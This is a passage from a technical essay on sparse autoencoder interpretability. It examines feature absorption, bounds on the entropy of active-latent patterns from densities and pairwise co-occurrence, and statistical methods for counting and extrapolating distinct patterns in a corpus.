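The difference is greatest when one feature implies another. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied an SAE for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B whose "starts with S" latent fires on most words starting with S but not on "short". A latent for "short" fires instead, and its decoder direction contains a small component of the "starts with S" direction. That component is about a fifth as large as in the "starts with S" latent, but the "short" latent fires about five times as strongly, so the reconstruction contains a similar amount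 of "starts with S". When Chanin and colleagues removed this component, switching off the "short" latent no longer had a significant effect on the model's ability to name the first letter.

Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption. It happens because training rewards sparsity. If "short" always comes with "starts with S", one latent can represent both, and the SAE uses one fewer active latent without losing accuracy. They confirmed this with a toy model of four features. When all four were independent, the SAE learned them perfectly. When one feature could occur only together with another, the general latent stopped firing whenever the specific one fired. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in SAEs that were wider or had a lower L0. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it misses cases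 in which several latents share the absorbed feature or the general latent still fires weakly.

Two latents can overlap without either implying the other. In another Gemma SAE, *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* traced 306 of the 682 S-words missed by the main latent to a latent for the letters "st". This latent also fires on tokens like "estanding", and only 56% of its tokens start with S. On words like "stasis", which fit both latents, the SAE uses the more specific "st" latent.

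### How absorption changes the recorded patterns

In the toy model, the general feature is active on 25% of inputs, and the specific feature is active on a fifth of those. The table shows the patterns an SAE would record for these two features.

| Active features | Share of inputs | Pattern without absorption | Pattern with full absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 75% | {} | {} |
| General only | 20% | {general} | {general} |
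| General and specific | 5% | {general, specific} | {specific} |

Absorption lowers these two latents' contribution to L0 from 0.30 to 0.25 but leaves the number of patterns and their frequencies unchanged. It also changes phi from 0.40 to −0.11, so an implication between features looks like mutual exclusion between latents. Absorption may explain some of the pairs that Clarke and colleagues found co-occurring less often than chance. They suspected it in one case, where Gemma's latents for "two" to "ten" co-occurred with each other but not with the latent for "one".

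An SAE can also save latents by using the general latent in place of the specific ones. Zhang (2026), in *HiPACE*, calls this absorption too and calculates when it pays off. Suppose a fruit salad recipe activates $k$ specific features, such as apple, banana and pear. If each active latent costs $\lambda$ in the training penalty, using one latent per fruit costs $k\lambda$. A single "fruit" latent costs $\lambda$ plus an error of $\alpha^2$ for each fruit, where $\alpha$ measures how much each fruit differs from fruit in general. The single latent is cheaper when

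$$\lambda > \alpha^2\,\frac{k}{k-1}.$$

Apple with banana and apple with pear would then both have the pattern {fruit}. This form of absorption therefore reduces the number of patterns, while the form in the table leaves it unchanged.

Partial absorption can increase the number of distinct active patterns. In the SAEs of *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, the probability that the general latent fired when the specific one did rose from 0.41 to 0.91 and then 0.99 as L0 increased. At 0.41, inputs with the same two features are split between the patterns {specific} and {general, specific}. In the sparsest TopK SAEs, with $k$ = 20, the general latent still had a positive score on 85% to 96% of the tokens where it was missing, but at least 20 other latents scored higher. Whether it appears in the pattern can therefore depend on how strongly unrelated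 latents fire. If ten general latents on a token could each drop out independently, a single combination of features could produce up to 1,024 active patterns.

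## Estimating the number of patterns from firing rates and pairs

To turn densities and co-occurrence into a count of patterns, we need a measure that takes account of how often each pattern occurs. Entropy does this. If a token has the active pattern $S$ with probability $P(S)$, the entropy of the patterns in bits is

$$H = -\sum_S P(S)\log_2 P(S).$$

The surprise of a pattern $S$ is $-\log_2 P(S)$. It is 1 bit for a pattern that occurs on half of all tokens and 10 bits for one that occurs on one token in 1,024. Entropy, $H$, is the average surprise, and $2^H$ is the effective number of patterns. Eight equally common patterns have an entropy of 3 bits, so their effective number is $2^3 = 8$. If some patterns are more common than others, $2^H$ is lower than the number of distinct patterns. "Rome is in Italy" had three patterns, with frequencies of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Their entropy is 1.5 bits,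 so the effective number is about 2.8.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, use the same formula to calculate an effective number of features rather than patterns. They take each latent's share of the total activation strength as its probability. A hundred equally strong latents that each fire independently on half of all tokens would count as 100 effective features but produce $2^{100}$ effective patterns.

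We can't calculate $H$ directly for a real SAE because we don't know the frequencies of all its patterns. But we can calculate upper bounds on $H$ from the densities, and lower those bounds with data on pairs.

### A limit from the densities

A latent with density $p$ has an entropy of its own,

$$h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

and the entropy of the patterns is at most the sum of these separate entropies.

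To prove this, let $Q(S)$ be the probability that pattern $S$ would have if all the latents fired independently at their measured densities. $Q(S)$ is a product with one factor per latent, so its surprise is a sum with one term per latent. Averaged over real tokens, that sum depends only on the densities and equals $\sum_i h(p_i)$. Since $\ln x \le x - 1$ for every positive $x$,

$$\sum_i h(p_i) - H = -\sum_S P(S)\log_2\frac{Q(S)}{P(S)} \;\ge\; \log_2 e\,\Bigl(1 - \sum_S Q(S)\Bigr) \ge 0,$$

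where the sums run over the patterns that occur. The two sides are equal only if the latents really are independent. For "Rome is in Italy", the separate entropies add up to 4.4 bits, or about 22 effective patterns instead of 2.8.

The proof works for any model $Q$ that assigns probabilities to patterns. The model's average surprisal on real tokens is an upper limit on $H$, and a more accurate model gives a tighter upper limit.

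For an SAE with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 64, the sum of the latents' entropies depends on how activity is spread across them. The sum is highest when all latents have the same density, 1/256. Each then has an entropy of 0.0369 bits, for a total of 604 bits. This is about 4 bits more than the base-2 logarithm of the number of ways to choose exactly 64 active latents, because the number of active latents would vary if they were independent.

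Suppose instead that 100 latents have a density of 0.3 and the rest share the remaining activity equally. The 100 dense latents make up 30 of the 64 active latents on an average token but contribute only 88 bits. The other 34 contribute 352 bits, so the total is 440. (Both totals are arithmetic on assumed densities, not measurements.)

In this example, a dense latent adds 2.9 bits each time it fires and a sparse one adds 10.3, so the number of active latents (L0) would be a poor substitute for bits here. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) treats L0 as the SAE's counterpart to the number of bits needed to send a message, which is convenient for theory.

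Even 440 bits is far too high to be informative about any existing corpus. In a corpus of two trillion tokens, the entropy of the patterns can't exceed 41 bits, which it would reach only if every token had a different pattern. The dependence between latents would have to remove more than 90% of the 440 bits to bring the limit below 41.

The same densities could come from an SAE with only three patterns: no latents active on 70% of tokens, only the 100 dense latents active on 29.8%, and every latent active on 0.2%. The entropy would then be 0.9 bits. No real SAE behaves like this, but we need co-occurrence data to rule it out.

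### One link per latent

The mutual information of two latents is the number of bits by which their joint entropy falls short of the sum of their separate entropies:

$$I(i;j) = h(p_i) + h(p_j) - H_{ij}.$$

For the earlier made-up pair of latents, one for time words and one for "Monday", the mutual information is 0.0046 bits. The "Monday" latent has an entropy of only 0.0114 bits, so knowing whether the time latent is active removes 41% of that entropy.

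Subtracting the mutual information of every pair from the sum of the latents' entropies would count some dependences more than once. For example, if three latents each fire half the time and always together, their separate entropies add up to 3 bits, and each of the three pairs has a mutual information of 1 bit. Subtracting all three leaves 0 bits, although there are two patterns and the true entropy is 1 bit.

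Subtracting along a tree avoids this. A tree links all the latents without forming any loops, so $m$ latents have $m-1$ links. For every tree,

$$H \le \sum_i h(p_i) - \sum_{(i,j)\,\in\,\text{tree}} I(i;j).$$

This holds because we can describe the latents one at a time, starting anywhere and moving outwards along the links. Once we know the state of its neighbour $j$, describing latent $i$ takes $h(p_i) - I(i;j)$ bits on average. Knowing the other latents described so far can only reduce this. For three identical latents that each fire half the time, the tree has two links and the total is exactly 1 bit.

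The tree with the highest total mutual information gives the lowest limit. Chow and Liu showed in 1968 that this tree can be found by going through the pairs from highest to lowest mutual information and adding each link unless it closes a loop. An SAE with 16,384 latents has 134 million pairs, which is manageable.

A tree can still miss most of the dependence between latents. If every latent had a neighbour as informative as the time latent is for "Monday", the best tree would lower the limit from 440 bits to about 260. The limit would fall below 41 bits only if a single neighbour removed, on average, over 90% of each latent's entropy.

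If weak links dominate, as Levinson argues, a tree leaves out much of the dependence. For a weak correlation $\varphi$, the mutual information is roughly $\varphi^2/(2\ln 2)$, or about four millionths of a bit at Levinson's average of 0.0023 for GPT-2 large. A tree of 20,479 such links would remove less than 0.1 bits, so nearly everything the best tree removes must come from unusually strong links. But if all 209 million pairs had this average correlation, their mutual information would add up to roughly 800 bits. The entropies of the SAE's individual features add up to at most 625 bits, so much of that total must be double counting, but the weak links could still matter a great deal together.

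A tree may remove only a little of the entropy, as recordings of real neurons show. Carcamo, Weaver and colleagues (2025), in *Minimax entropy*, applied the method to 45 recordings of about 10,000 neurons each in the visual cortex of mice. The best tree used 0.02% of the possible pairs and removed 9% of the entropy that the neurons would have if they were independent. A network with some loops and twice as many links removed 11%. Carcamo and colleagues see this as a success, because so few links captured so much and random trees captured almost nothing. The result is discouraging for counting patterns, however, because if SAE latents behaved like these neurons, the best tree would lower the entropy from 440 bits only to 400.

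### All pairs at once

The *pairwise maximum-entropy model* is the distribution of patterns with the highest entropy among all those that match the densities and the joint counts for every pair. The true distribution also matches them, so the model's entropy is an upper limit on the true distribution's entropy. This limit is at least as low as the one from any tree, because a tree uses only some of the pairs.

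If $s_i$ is 1 when latent $i$ is active and 0 otherwise, the model has the form

$$P(s) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Bigl(\sum_i \theta_i s_i + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,s_i s_j\Bigr).$$

The number $\theta_i$ sets how readily latent $i$ fires by itself. The coupling $J_{ij}$ is positive if latents $i$ and $j$ tend to fire together more than the other latents explain, and negative if they tend to exclude each other. The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the Ising model, which physicists use for magnets. Fitting it means adjusting $\theta$ and $J$ until the model's densities and joint counts match the measured ones.

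Pairwise co-occurrence captures some dependencies between latents but misses others, as two small examples show. In the first, four latents each have a density of 0.25 and exactly one is active on each token, so there are four patterns. In the second, three latents each have a density of 0.5 and the number of active latents is always even. The patterns are {}, {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}, all equally common, so any two latents determine the third.

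| Method | Four latents, one active at a time | Three latents, any two determine the third |
|---|---|---|
| Densities only | 3.25 bits (9.5 patterns) | 3 bits (8 patterns) |
| Best tree | 2.88 bits (7.3 patterns) | 3 bits (8 patterns) |
| Pairwise model | 2 bits (4 patterns) | 3 bits (8 patterns) |
| True distribution | 2 bits (4 patterns) | 2 bits (4 patterns) |

In the first example, each pair has a mutual information of 0.123 bits, but a tree can include only three of the six pairs. Latents without a direct link can still fire together in the tree model. The pairwise model includes all six pairs, so no two latents can fire together. Since the densities add up to 1, exactly one latent must then be active on every token, and the model gives the right answer.

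In the second example, every pair of latents looks independent, because each latent fires half the time and the two fire together a quarter of the time. No amount of data on pairs would reveal that half of the eight combinations never occur.

### What happened with real neurons

Neuroscientists have studied whether pairs are enough in practice for two decades. For *Weak pairwise correlations imply strongly correlated network states in a neural population* (2006), Schneidman, Berry and colleagues recorded 40 ganglion cells, which carry the retina's output to the brain, in a salamander retina shown films of natural scenes. In each 20-millisecond window, a cell either fires or stays silent, so a group of cells has a pattern of active cells much as an SAE has a pattern of active features.

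Most correlations between cells were weak, with 90% of them between −0.02 and 0.1, but the cells as a group were far from independent. Windows with ten active cells occurred several times a minute, whereas independent cells with the same firing rates would produce one every three weeks.

For groups of ten cells, Schneidman and colleagues could measure the frequencies of all 1,024 patterns and calculate the true entropy from them. The pairwise model, with only 55 parameters, accounted for about 90% of the gap between the independent entropy and the true entropy. This suggests that three-way dependences like the one in the second example contributed little.

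It was less clear what would happen in larger groups. The gap grew with the square of the number of cells, while the independent entropy grew only in proportion to the number of cells. If both trends continued, the gap would equal the independent entropy at about 200 cells, and the whole group would be stuck in a single pattern. Schneidman and colleagues pointed out that this doesn't literally happen, since the cells' activity keeps changing. Roudi, Nirenberg and Latham (2008), in *Pairwise maximum entropy models for studying large biological systems*, argued that a good fit to a small group often has no predictive value for a large one. They found that most of the neural systems studied by then were below the crossover size at which a good fit starts to be predictive.

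*Spin glass models for a network of real neurons* (2009) extended the pairwise model to 40 cells. Tkačik, Marre and colleagues extended it to 120 in *Searching for collective behavior in a network of real neurons* (2013). The model's errors were small at 40 cells but larger at 100, where its estimate of how often all the cells are silent was off by almost a factor of three. They largely fixed this by also making the model match how often each number of cells fires at once. The improved model's entropy for 120 cells was about 20 bits, or roughly a million effective patterns. The gap between the model's entropy and that of independent cells was still growing faster than the number of cells, but more slowly than its square.

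The upper limit holds however badly the pairwise model fits, but these errors mean it may be well above the true value. A TopK SAE wouldn't need the extra correction if it has exactly $k$ active latents on every token. The densities and joint counts determine the variance of the number of active latents. That variance is zero here, so the pairwise model must also have exactly $k$ active latents on every token.

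*Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* (2024), a review of this work, notes that weak but widespread correlations seem to be common in many parts of the brain. Levinson's results suggest that SAE latents are also weakly but widely correlated. But pairwise models may not work as well for SAEs as they did for the retina, because the retinal models covered at most 120 cells, while an SAE has tens of thousands of latents. SAE training also affects, by design, which latents fire together.

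### The pairwise model for an SAE

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) applied the pairwise model to patterns from a BatchTopK SAE with 32,768 latents and $k$ = 64, trained on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. They wanted to find groups of latents that together represent one continuous quantity, such as temperature or colour, so they examined the couplings and did not calculate an entropy.

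The couplings clearly separated three known groups in a test, as did the rate at which one latent fires given that another does, but similarity between decoder directions failed to separate them. Bhalla and colleagues prefer couplings to raw co-occurrence because a latent that fires nearly everywhere gets a high $\theta_i$ but only weak couplings, and because the couplings leave out correlations that other latents explain.

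They distinguish three ways an SAE can represent a continuous quantity. In the first, a small fixed group of latents fires for every value and only how strongly they fire changes, which gives positive couplings. In the second, each latent covers its own part of the range, which gives negative couplings. In the third, several overlapping latents cover each part, which gives mixed couplings. The SAEs they trained on Llama were mostly in the third state.

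The number of patterns differs greatly between these cases. A fixed group adds one pattern, however many values the quantity takes. Twenty latents with separate ranges add about twenty. If twenty latents overlap and each fires on a single stretch of the range, each switches on once and off once, so there are at most 40 switching points and 41 patterns, or 5.4 bits. If each of these latents covers a fifth of the range, their separate entropies add up to 14.4 bits, so dependence among many latents can remove most of the bits that their densities suggest. Real latents can switch more often than in this example. Bhalla and colleagues found latents for calendar years that track the last digit and so fire once every ten years.

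Calculating the entropy of such a model would be difficult. With 32,768 latents, it has 537 million couplings. Bhalla and colleagues describe a fitting method that predicts each latent from all the others, with a penalty that favours fewer couplings. The fitted model may not match the measured joint counts exactly, so its entropy isn't guaranteed to be an upper limit. Its average surprisal on real tokens would be an upper limit, but calculating that requires $Z$, a sum over every possible pattern.

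Tkačik and colleagues could calculate $Z$ directly from how often all their cells were silent at once, which was much of the time. This method fails for a TopK SAE, which practically never has an empty pattern. Their other two methods simulate the model many times, which would take far more computation for an SAE than for 120 cells.

A more practical option might be a neural network that predicts the latents one at a time, each from the ones before it. Its probabilities add up to 1 automatically, so its average surprise on new tokens would give an upper limit without computing $Z$. It could also learn dependencies among three or more latents, which the pairwise model can't represent.

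### Bits for strengths and bits for patterns

There are published figures for the number of bits in an SAE's output, but they measure more than the pattern. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat an SAE as a way of sending activations to someone else. The sender transmits the decoder once, which adds little to the total for a large dataset. For each token, the message then has to specify which latents are active and how strong each one is. With $B$ bits for each strength, they give the approximate upper limit

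$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 m).$$

For an SAE on layer 8 of GPT-2 with an L0 of 65, 25,000 latents and 7 bits per strength, this gives 1,405 bits per token. Sending GPT-2's 768 activation values directly at the same precision would take 5,376 bits, although this comparison slightly favors the SAE because it captures only 93% of the variance.

Of the 1,405 bits, 455 describe strengths and 950 identify the active latents. The 950 bits are too many for a count of patterns because they include the order in which the message lists the latents. Dividing by the 65! possible orders removes 302 bits and leaves about 647, the logarithm of the binomial coefficient, so fewer than half of the 1,405 bits describe the pattern.

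A proof that split inputs by strength as well as by pattern, using 7 bits per strength, would have $2^{455}$ times as many possible cases.

Ayonrinde and colleagues also describe a more precise method. They round the strengths, calculate the entropy of each latent's values separately, and add up the results. For a latent with density $p_i$, this entropy has two parts:

$$h(p_i) + p_i \times (\text{entropy of the strength when active}).$$

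The first parts sum to the limit from the densities, and the second parts sum to at most $L_0 \times B$. So this method also ignores dependence between latents, and its total is an upper limit on the joint entropy of the patterns and strengths.

They tested the method on images of handwritten digits, comparing SAEs with the same reconstruction error at roughly 5 bits per strength. The message was shortest at an intermediate L0, where the latents looked like pen strokes. With a higher L0, most of the bits went to strengths, and the latents looked like small fragments. With a lower L0, the SAE had to be much wider, so identifying the active latents took more bits, and the latents began to look like whole digits. The GPT-2 figure comes only from the formula.

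The sum of the latents' entropies can also change when the patterns don't. In the earlier toy model of feature absorption, the true entropy is 0.99 bits with or without absorption. Without absorption, the two latents have densities 0.25 and 0.05, and their entropies sum to 1.10 bits. With full absorption, the densities are 0.20 and 0.05, and the sum is 1.01 bits. A scheme that Ayonrinde and colleagues propose would reach the true figure by describing the specific feature only when the general one is active. With two latents, its result equals the tree limit.

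### Why the effective number is not the number of cases

We couldn't determine how many patterns occur from $H$, even if we knew it exactly. Suppose one pattern covers 99% of tokens and a million others share the remaining 1% equally. The entropy is 0.28 bits and the effective number of patterns is 1.2, although 1,000,001 occur.

Whether this matters depends on the theorem. A proof about average accuracy could cover only the common pattern, count all other inputs as wrong, and still guarantee up to 99% accuracy. But a proof that the model never makes a certain mistake has to cover every pattern, however rare.

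The effective number can also be misleading for averages. Suppose one pattern covers half of all tokens and the other half is spread evenly over $2^{60}$ patterns. The entropy is 31 bits, so there are about two billion effective patterns. But the two billion most common patterns cover hardly more than the 50% of tokens covered by the first one alone, and covering 51% takes about $2 \times 10^{16}$ patterns.

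A known entropy $H$ gives a much weaker guarantee, that $2^{10H}$ patterns are always enough to cover 90% of tokens. Surprise is never negative and averages $H$, so it can exceed $10H$ on at most 10% of tokens. The patterns on the remaining tokens each have a probability of at least $2^{-10H}$, so there can be at most $2^{10H}$ of them. For an entropy of 20 bits, this bound is $2^{200}$ patterns, while the effective number is about a million.

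The retinal recordings show that pattern frequencies can be very uneven. Tkačik and colleagues estimated about a million effective patterns for 120 cells. Their roughly 283,000 observations contained 127,000 distinct patterns, of which 118,000 occurred only once, so a proof that covered only the patterns seen more than once would have missed about 42% of the observations. Yet patterns repeated far more often than they would if a million patterns were equally likely. According to their model, about 10% of the observations had patterns so rare that each would occur roughly once in fifty years of recording.

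Firing rates and pairs can give an upper limit on the effective number of patterns, but not on the number of realised patterns. The number of realised patterns is at least $2^H$ but can be higher by any factor, so an upper limit on $H$ doesn't limit it. To rule out a pattern, we would have to know that some of its latents can never fire together. If they never fire together in a sample, that shows only that the combination is rare.

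## Counting distinct patterns in a corpus and comparing them with the inputs

Feature densities and pairwise co-occurrence limit the number of possible patterns but don't determine how many real text produces. The most direct way to find out is to run text through the model and count the distinct patterns.

### The direct method

The count takes one pass over a sample of $N$ tokens:

1. Run the model on the text, and run the SAE on the activations of one layer.
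2. For each token, list the index numbers of the active latents in increasing order.
3. Turn the list into a hash, a number of fixed length that is always the same for the same list and almost certainly different for different lists.
4. Keep a table of the hashes with a counter for each, and note the number of distinct hashes at regular intervals.
5. Plot the number of distinct patterns against the number of tokens.

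A 128-bit hash takes 16 bytes, so the hashes for a billion tokens fit into 16 gigabytes. With 64-bit hashes, two trillion tokens would produce up to about 108,000 false matches. These would hardly affect the count, but they would ruin the methods below that depend on rare repeats. Almost all the computation goes into running the model, which researchers often do anyway. Sun and colleagues ran 100 million tokens through their TopK SAEs to measure densities, and they could have hashed the patterns in the same pass.

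The slope of the curve is the fraction of additional tokens whose pattern has not appeared before. If the curve is a straight line with slope 1, every token has its own pattern, and grouping tokens by pattern does not reduce the work in a proof. A straight line with slope 0.3 means about three tokens per pattern, however large the sample. If the curve flattens, the sample contains nearly all the patterns that this kind of text produces, so a proof that covers them would also cover nearly all further text of the same kind.

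The curve could also keep rising at a slowing rate, as it does for words. *Complex systems approach to natural language* (2024) describes Heaps' law, under which the number of distinct words in a text of $N$ words is roughly $C N^{\eta}$, with $\eta$ between 0 and 1. In very long texts, growth slows further. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) cites an analysis of texts of up to about a billion words in which the exponent never rose with length. If patterns followed such a law with $\eta$ = 0.5, a hundred times as many tokens would produce ten times as many patterns. The list of patterns would never be complete, but each pattern would cover more tokens on average as the corpus grew.

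### Existing counts

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a count of the distinct SAE patterns in a corpus, for any layer, width or L0. The closest result for an SAE covers only part of each pattern. In *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control*, Li and Shen (2026) studied whether a few latents of the small language model SmolLM2 contain enough information to decide between helping with a request, refusing it and asking for clarification. They ranked latents by how much each helped with this decision and recorded which of the top latents were active on each of 96 made-up requests.

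The 96 requests produced all four possible on-off combinations of two latents. With eight latents, they produced 38 combinations in one SAE and 17 in a second SAE, which differed from the first only in its random initialisation and training order. With 64, every request had a different combination in both SAEs, so the full patterns, which include those 64 latents, must also all differ. Li and Shen had chosen the latents using 144 other requests on different topics. With 16 latents, 99% of the 96 new requests had a combination that none of the 144 had produced, so cases drawn from the 144 would have covered almost none of the 96.

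These latents were selected because they vary usefully. Combinations of 64 random latents hardly helped with the decision, presumably because those latents were nearly always off.

In *ISBC*, Iacus and Qi (2026) counted patterns on a larger scale, but for whole documents and with a much smaller code. They trained a network to compress a text's embedding (a single vector for the whole text) into 8, 16 or 32 on-off units, with a target for how many should be on. This resembles a very narrow SAE that doesn't record activation strengths. With a target of six active units, 127,600 short news items produced 78 distinct patterns with 8 units, 12,174 with 16 and 48,371 with 32.

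| Width | Target for active units | Effective number of patterns | Documents with a pattern of their own | Chance that two random documents match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | 21 | 0% | 7.3% |
| 16 | 6 | 2,560 | 3% | 0.15% |
| 32 | 6 | 19,000 | 24% | 0.024% |
| 32 | 8 | 50,000 | 50% | 0.0079% |
| 32 | 16 | 90,000 | 75% | 0.0014% |

At width 16, pattern frequencies are very uneven. The 422 most common patterns cover half of the documents and the 2,257 most common cover 80%, while 4,445 patterns occur only once.

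Iacus and Qi's results also show that width, L0 and density alone do little to determine the effective number of patterns. With a width of 16 and a target of six, this number ranged from 521 to 6,489 across five embedding models. When they removed the reconstruction error from the training objective, it fell from about 2,500 to 47, although each unit was still on about as often as before.

The largest count comes from a mixture-of-experts model, whose routers choose a few sub-networks (experts) for each token. Gu, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts*, used the direct method on a model with 24 layers and 16 experts per layer. They recorded the top-ranked expert at every layer for 7.18 million tokens and hashed the paths. They found 6,263,708 distinct paths, or 87 per 100 tokens. In a second model, whose routers share weights within blocks of four layers,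 they found 5,109,282, or 71 per 100. Both figures would probably be higher if the paths included all four experts that each layer uses.

### The wrong comparison

A corpus of $N$ tokens can contain at most $N$ distinct SAE patterns, so a small share of the possible patterns is no evidence that there are few cases. Even if all two trillion tokens of a corpus had different patterns, they would use only one in $2^{559}$ of the $2^{600}$ patterns possible with 64 of 16,384 latents active. The same limit applies to the paths counted by Gu and colleagues, who point out that tokens cluster into a small fraction of about $10^{29}$ possible paths. That fraction is roughly $10^{-22}$, but it would be about as small if each of the 7.18 million tokens had taken a different path. To judge whether there are few cases, we have to compare the number of patterns with the number of tokens.

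Entropy measured from a sample has the same problem. Gu and colleagues report 22.20 bits for the first model, but a sample of 7.18 million tokens can't give more than 22.78 bits, so the figure mainly reflects sample size. Iacus and Qi's entropy for the last row of the table is 16.45 bits. A standard correction for sample size raises it to 17.05 bits, more than the 16.96 bits their documents would give if all their patterns differed.

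Gu and colleagues have better evidence that a model can work with few paths. They restricted the router to the 500 paths most common early in training, then continued training. Average benchmark accuracy was 48.86%, compared with 48.71% without the restriction. It was 48.18% with 100 paths and 46.22% with ten. So developers could perhaps build models with fewer cases, although this doesn't reduce the number in existing models.

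### The frequencies of single latents

More is known about how often individual latents fire. In *Latent Terms*, Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 32,768 latents, 16 of them active per token, on models for document search. The frequencies roughly followed Zipf's law, under which the $r$-th most common word occurs about $1/r$ times as often as the most common one. The main exception was a group of latents that fire nearly everywhere. The distribution has to flatten somewhat at the top, because under an exact Zipf law with these numbers the most common latent would fire on 146% of tokens.

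Zipf's law here describes single latents, so it doesn't imply that the curve for distinct patterns must bend. For words, Zipf's law does lead to Heaps' law under mild assumptions. But a growing sample will soon contain all 32,768 latents, while new combinations of them can keep appearing.

### Estimating what the sample missed

The counters from the direct method also contain information about patterns that the sample missed. Let $f_1$ be the number of patterns that occur exactly once, $f_2$ the number that occur twice, and so on. Suppose a sample of a million tokens has $f_1$ = 600,000, $f_2$ = 100,000, $f_3$ = 20,000 and $f_4$ = 5,000, and a hundred very common patterns account for the remaining 120,000 tokens. The sample then contains 725,100 distinct patterns.

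The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next token has a new pattern is $f_1/N$, here 60%. This is because if we remove one token from the sample, its pattern is new to the rest exactly when it occurs only once, which is true of $f_1$ of the $N$ tokens. The remaining share, $1 - f_1/N$, is the sample's coverage, which estimates how much new text a proof could cover if it handled every pattern in the sample.

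For Iacus and Qi's code of width 16, $f_1/N$ is 4,445/127,600, so the estimated coverage is 96.5%. In the last row of the table, it is about 25%. Gu and colleagues don't report $f_1$, but we can calculate a minimum from their totals. Every path that occurs more than once accounts for at least two tokens, so at least $2 \times 6{,}263{,}708 - 7{,}180{,}000$, or about 5.3 million, paths occur only once. A proof with one case for every path in the sample would therefore cover at most about a quarter of new tokens in the first model. The same calculation gives at most 58% for the second model.

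*Estimating the Shannon Entropy Using the Pitman–Yor Process* (2026) calls Good–Turing reliable for estimating the probability of unseen items, but the method assumes that the order of the tokens doesn't matter. Neighbouring tokens share a topic and often a phrase, so a pattern may occur five times in one document and never again. *Forking* (2026) tested a Good–Turing estimate on text, using training data to predict how often a familiar context in new text would have a continuation that had not followed it before. The estimated rate fell as contexts became more common, as the actual rate did, but it was too low overall. For SAE patterns, it is safer to set aside whole documents and count how many of their tokens have patterns that occur in the rest of the corpus.

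Chao's lower bound, from 1984, estimates the minimum number of patterns that exist but are missing from the sample:

$$f_0 \ge \frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}.$$

The bound assumes independent draws from a fixed distribution. If $\lambda_S$ is the expected number of occurrences of pattern $S$, the expected values of $f_0$, $f_1$ and $2f_2$ are close to the sums over all patterns of $e^{-\lambda_S}$, $\lambda_S e^{-\lambda_S}$ and $\lambda_S^2 e^{-\lambda_S}$, respectively. The bound follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the square of the second sum is at most the product of the other two. In the example, at least 1.8 million patterns are unseen, for a total of at least 2.5 million. The bound is exact only if all patterns are equally common. Otherwise the true number may be higher by any factor, so a low bound doesn't show that there are few patterns.

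A third method extrapolates the growth curve. If we collect $t$ times as many further tokens as we already have, the expected number of new patterns is

$$U(t) = t f_1 - t^2 f_2 + t^3 f_3 - t^4 f_4 + \dots$$

Good and Toulmin published this formula in 1956, and it also assumes independent draws. Doubling the example sample ($t = 1$) should add about 600,000 − 100,000 + 20,000 − 5,000 = 515,000 patterns. For $t = 10$, however, the first four terms add up to −34 million, because the powers of $t$ magnify the random errors in the counts. *UCS* (2026) uses the formula to choose examples for prompts. To limit this problem, it cuts off the high counts, optionally fits a smooth curve to the rest, and replaces negative results with zero. In a test on Shakespeare's vocabulary, *Nonparametric Inference on Unlabeled Histograms* (2025) made more accurate predictions by first estimating the whole distribution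 of frequencies by maximum likelihood, especially when the text at least doubled.

No such method can extrapolate very far without further assumptions. Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu proved in 2016 that the range of reliable prediction, as a multiple of the sample size, grows only with the logarithm of the sample size. The natural logarithm of a billion is about 21, so we can't expect to use a billion tokens to predict the number of patterns in two trillion, which is 2,000 times as many.

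### Counting repeated pairs

When nearly every pattern in a sample is new, the few repeats can still be used to estimate the total number of patterns. A sample of $N$ tokens has about $N^2/2$ pairs of tokens. If there are $M$ equally likely patterns, each pair matches with probability $1/M$, so we expect $N^2/(2M)$ matching pairs, as in the birthday problem. Dividing $N^2/2$ by the number of matches therefore gives an estimate of $M$. We can expect at least one match if $M$ is at most $N^2/2$, which is about $2^{59}$ for a billion tokens. In 1981, the physicist Shang-keng Ma proposed estimating entropy from such coincidences. When repeats are rare and nearly all of them are pairs, Chao's bound gives practically the same number.

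Real patterns aren't equally likely, so in general the method estimates the matching probability

$$C = \sum_S P(S)^2.$$

Its inverse, $1/C$, is never larger than the effective number $2^H$. Coincidences therefore give a lower limit on entropy, while densities and pairs of latents give an upper one. The matching probability also limits how few patterns a proof can use. If $n$ patterns together cover a share $q$ of tokens, their squared probabilities add up to at least $q^2/n$, so

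$$n \ge \frac{q^2}{C}.$$

In Iacus and Qi's data for width 16, $1/C$ is about 680 and the effective number is 2,560. The lower bound on the number of patterns needed to cover half of the documents is 170, and the actual number is 422.

If a billion tokens produced no match, $C$ would very probably be below $2^{-57}$. Covering half of all tokens would then take at least $2^{55}$ patterns, and covering a tenth would take more than $2^{50}$. This assumes the tokens are close to independent draws, so they should ideally come from different documents.

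Finding only a few matches is harder to interpret, because common patterns dominate $C$. If one pattern covers half of all tokens and $2^{60}$ rare ones share the rest, as in the earlier example, $1/C$ is about 4. We can reduce this problem by removing the most common patterns or by counting matches separately within groups of tokens, such as those with the same number of active latents.

The number of active latents can greatly affect the chance that two inputs have the same pattern. If the units of a code are independent, this chance is the product of the chances that the inputs match on each unit, as *Relational Compression* (2026) sets out. For 16,384 latents that fire independently, each on one token in 256, the product is about $2^{-185}$. This is far higher than the $2^{-604}$ one might estimate from the code's entropy of 604 bits, because about 78% of the matches would be between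 tokens on which no latent fires. Such matches can't occur in a TopK SAE that always has $k$ active latents.

Even $2^{-185}$ is far too small to produce a match among a billion tokens. If latents had these densities, any repeats outside copied text and the start of a text would show that the latents depend on each other strongly enough to affect the count.

### Patterns, tokens and texts for Gemma 2 2B

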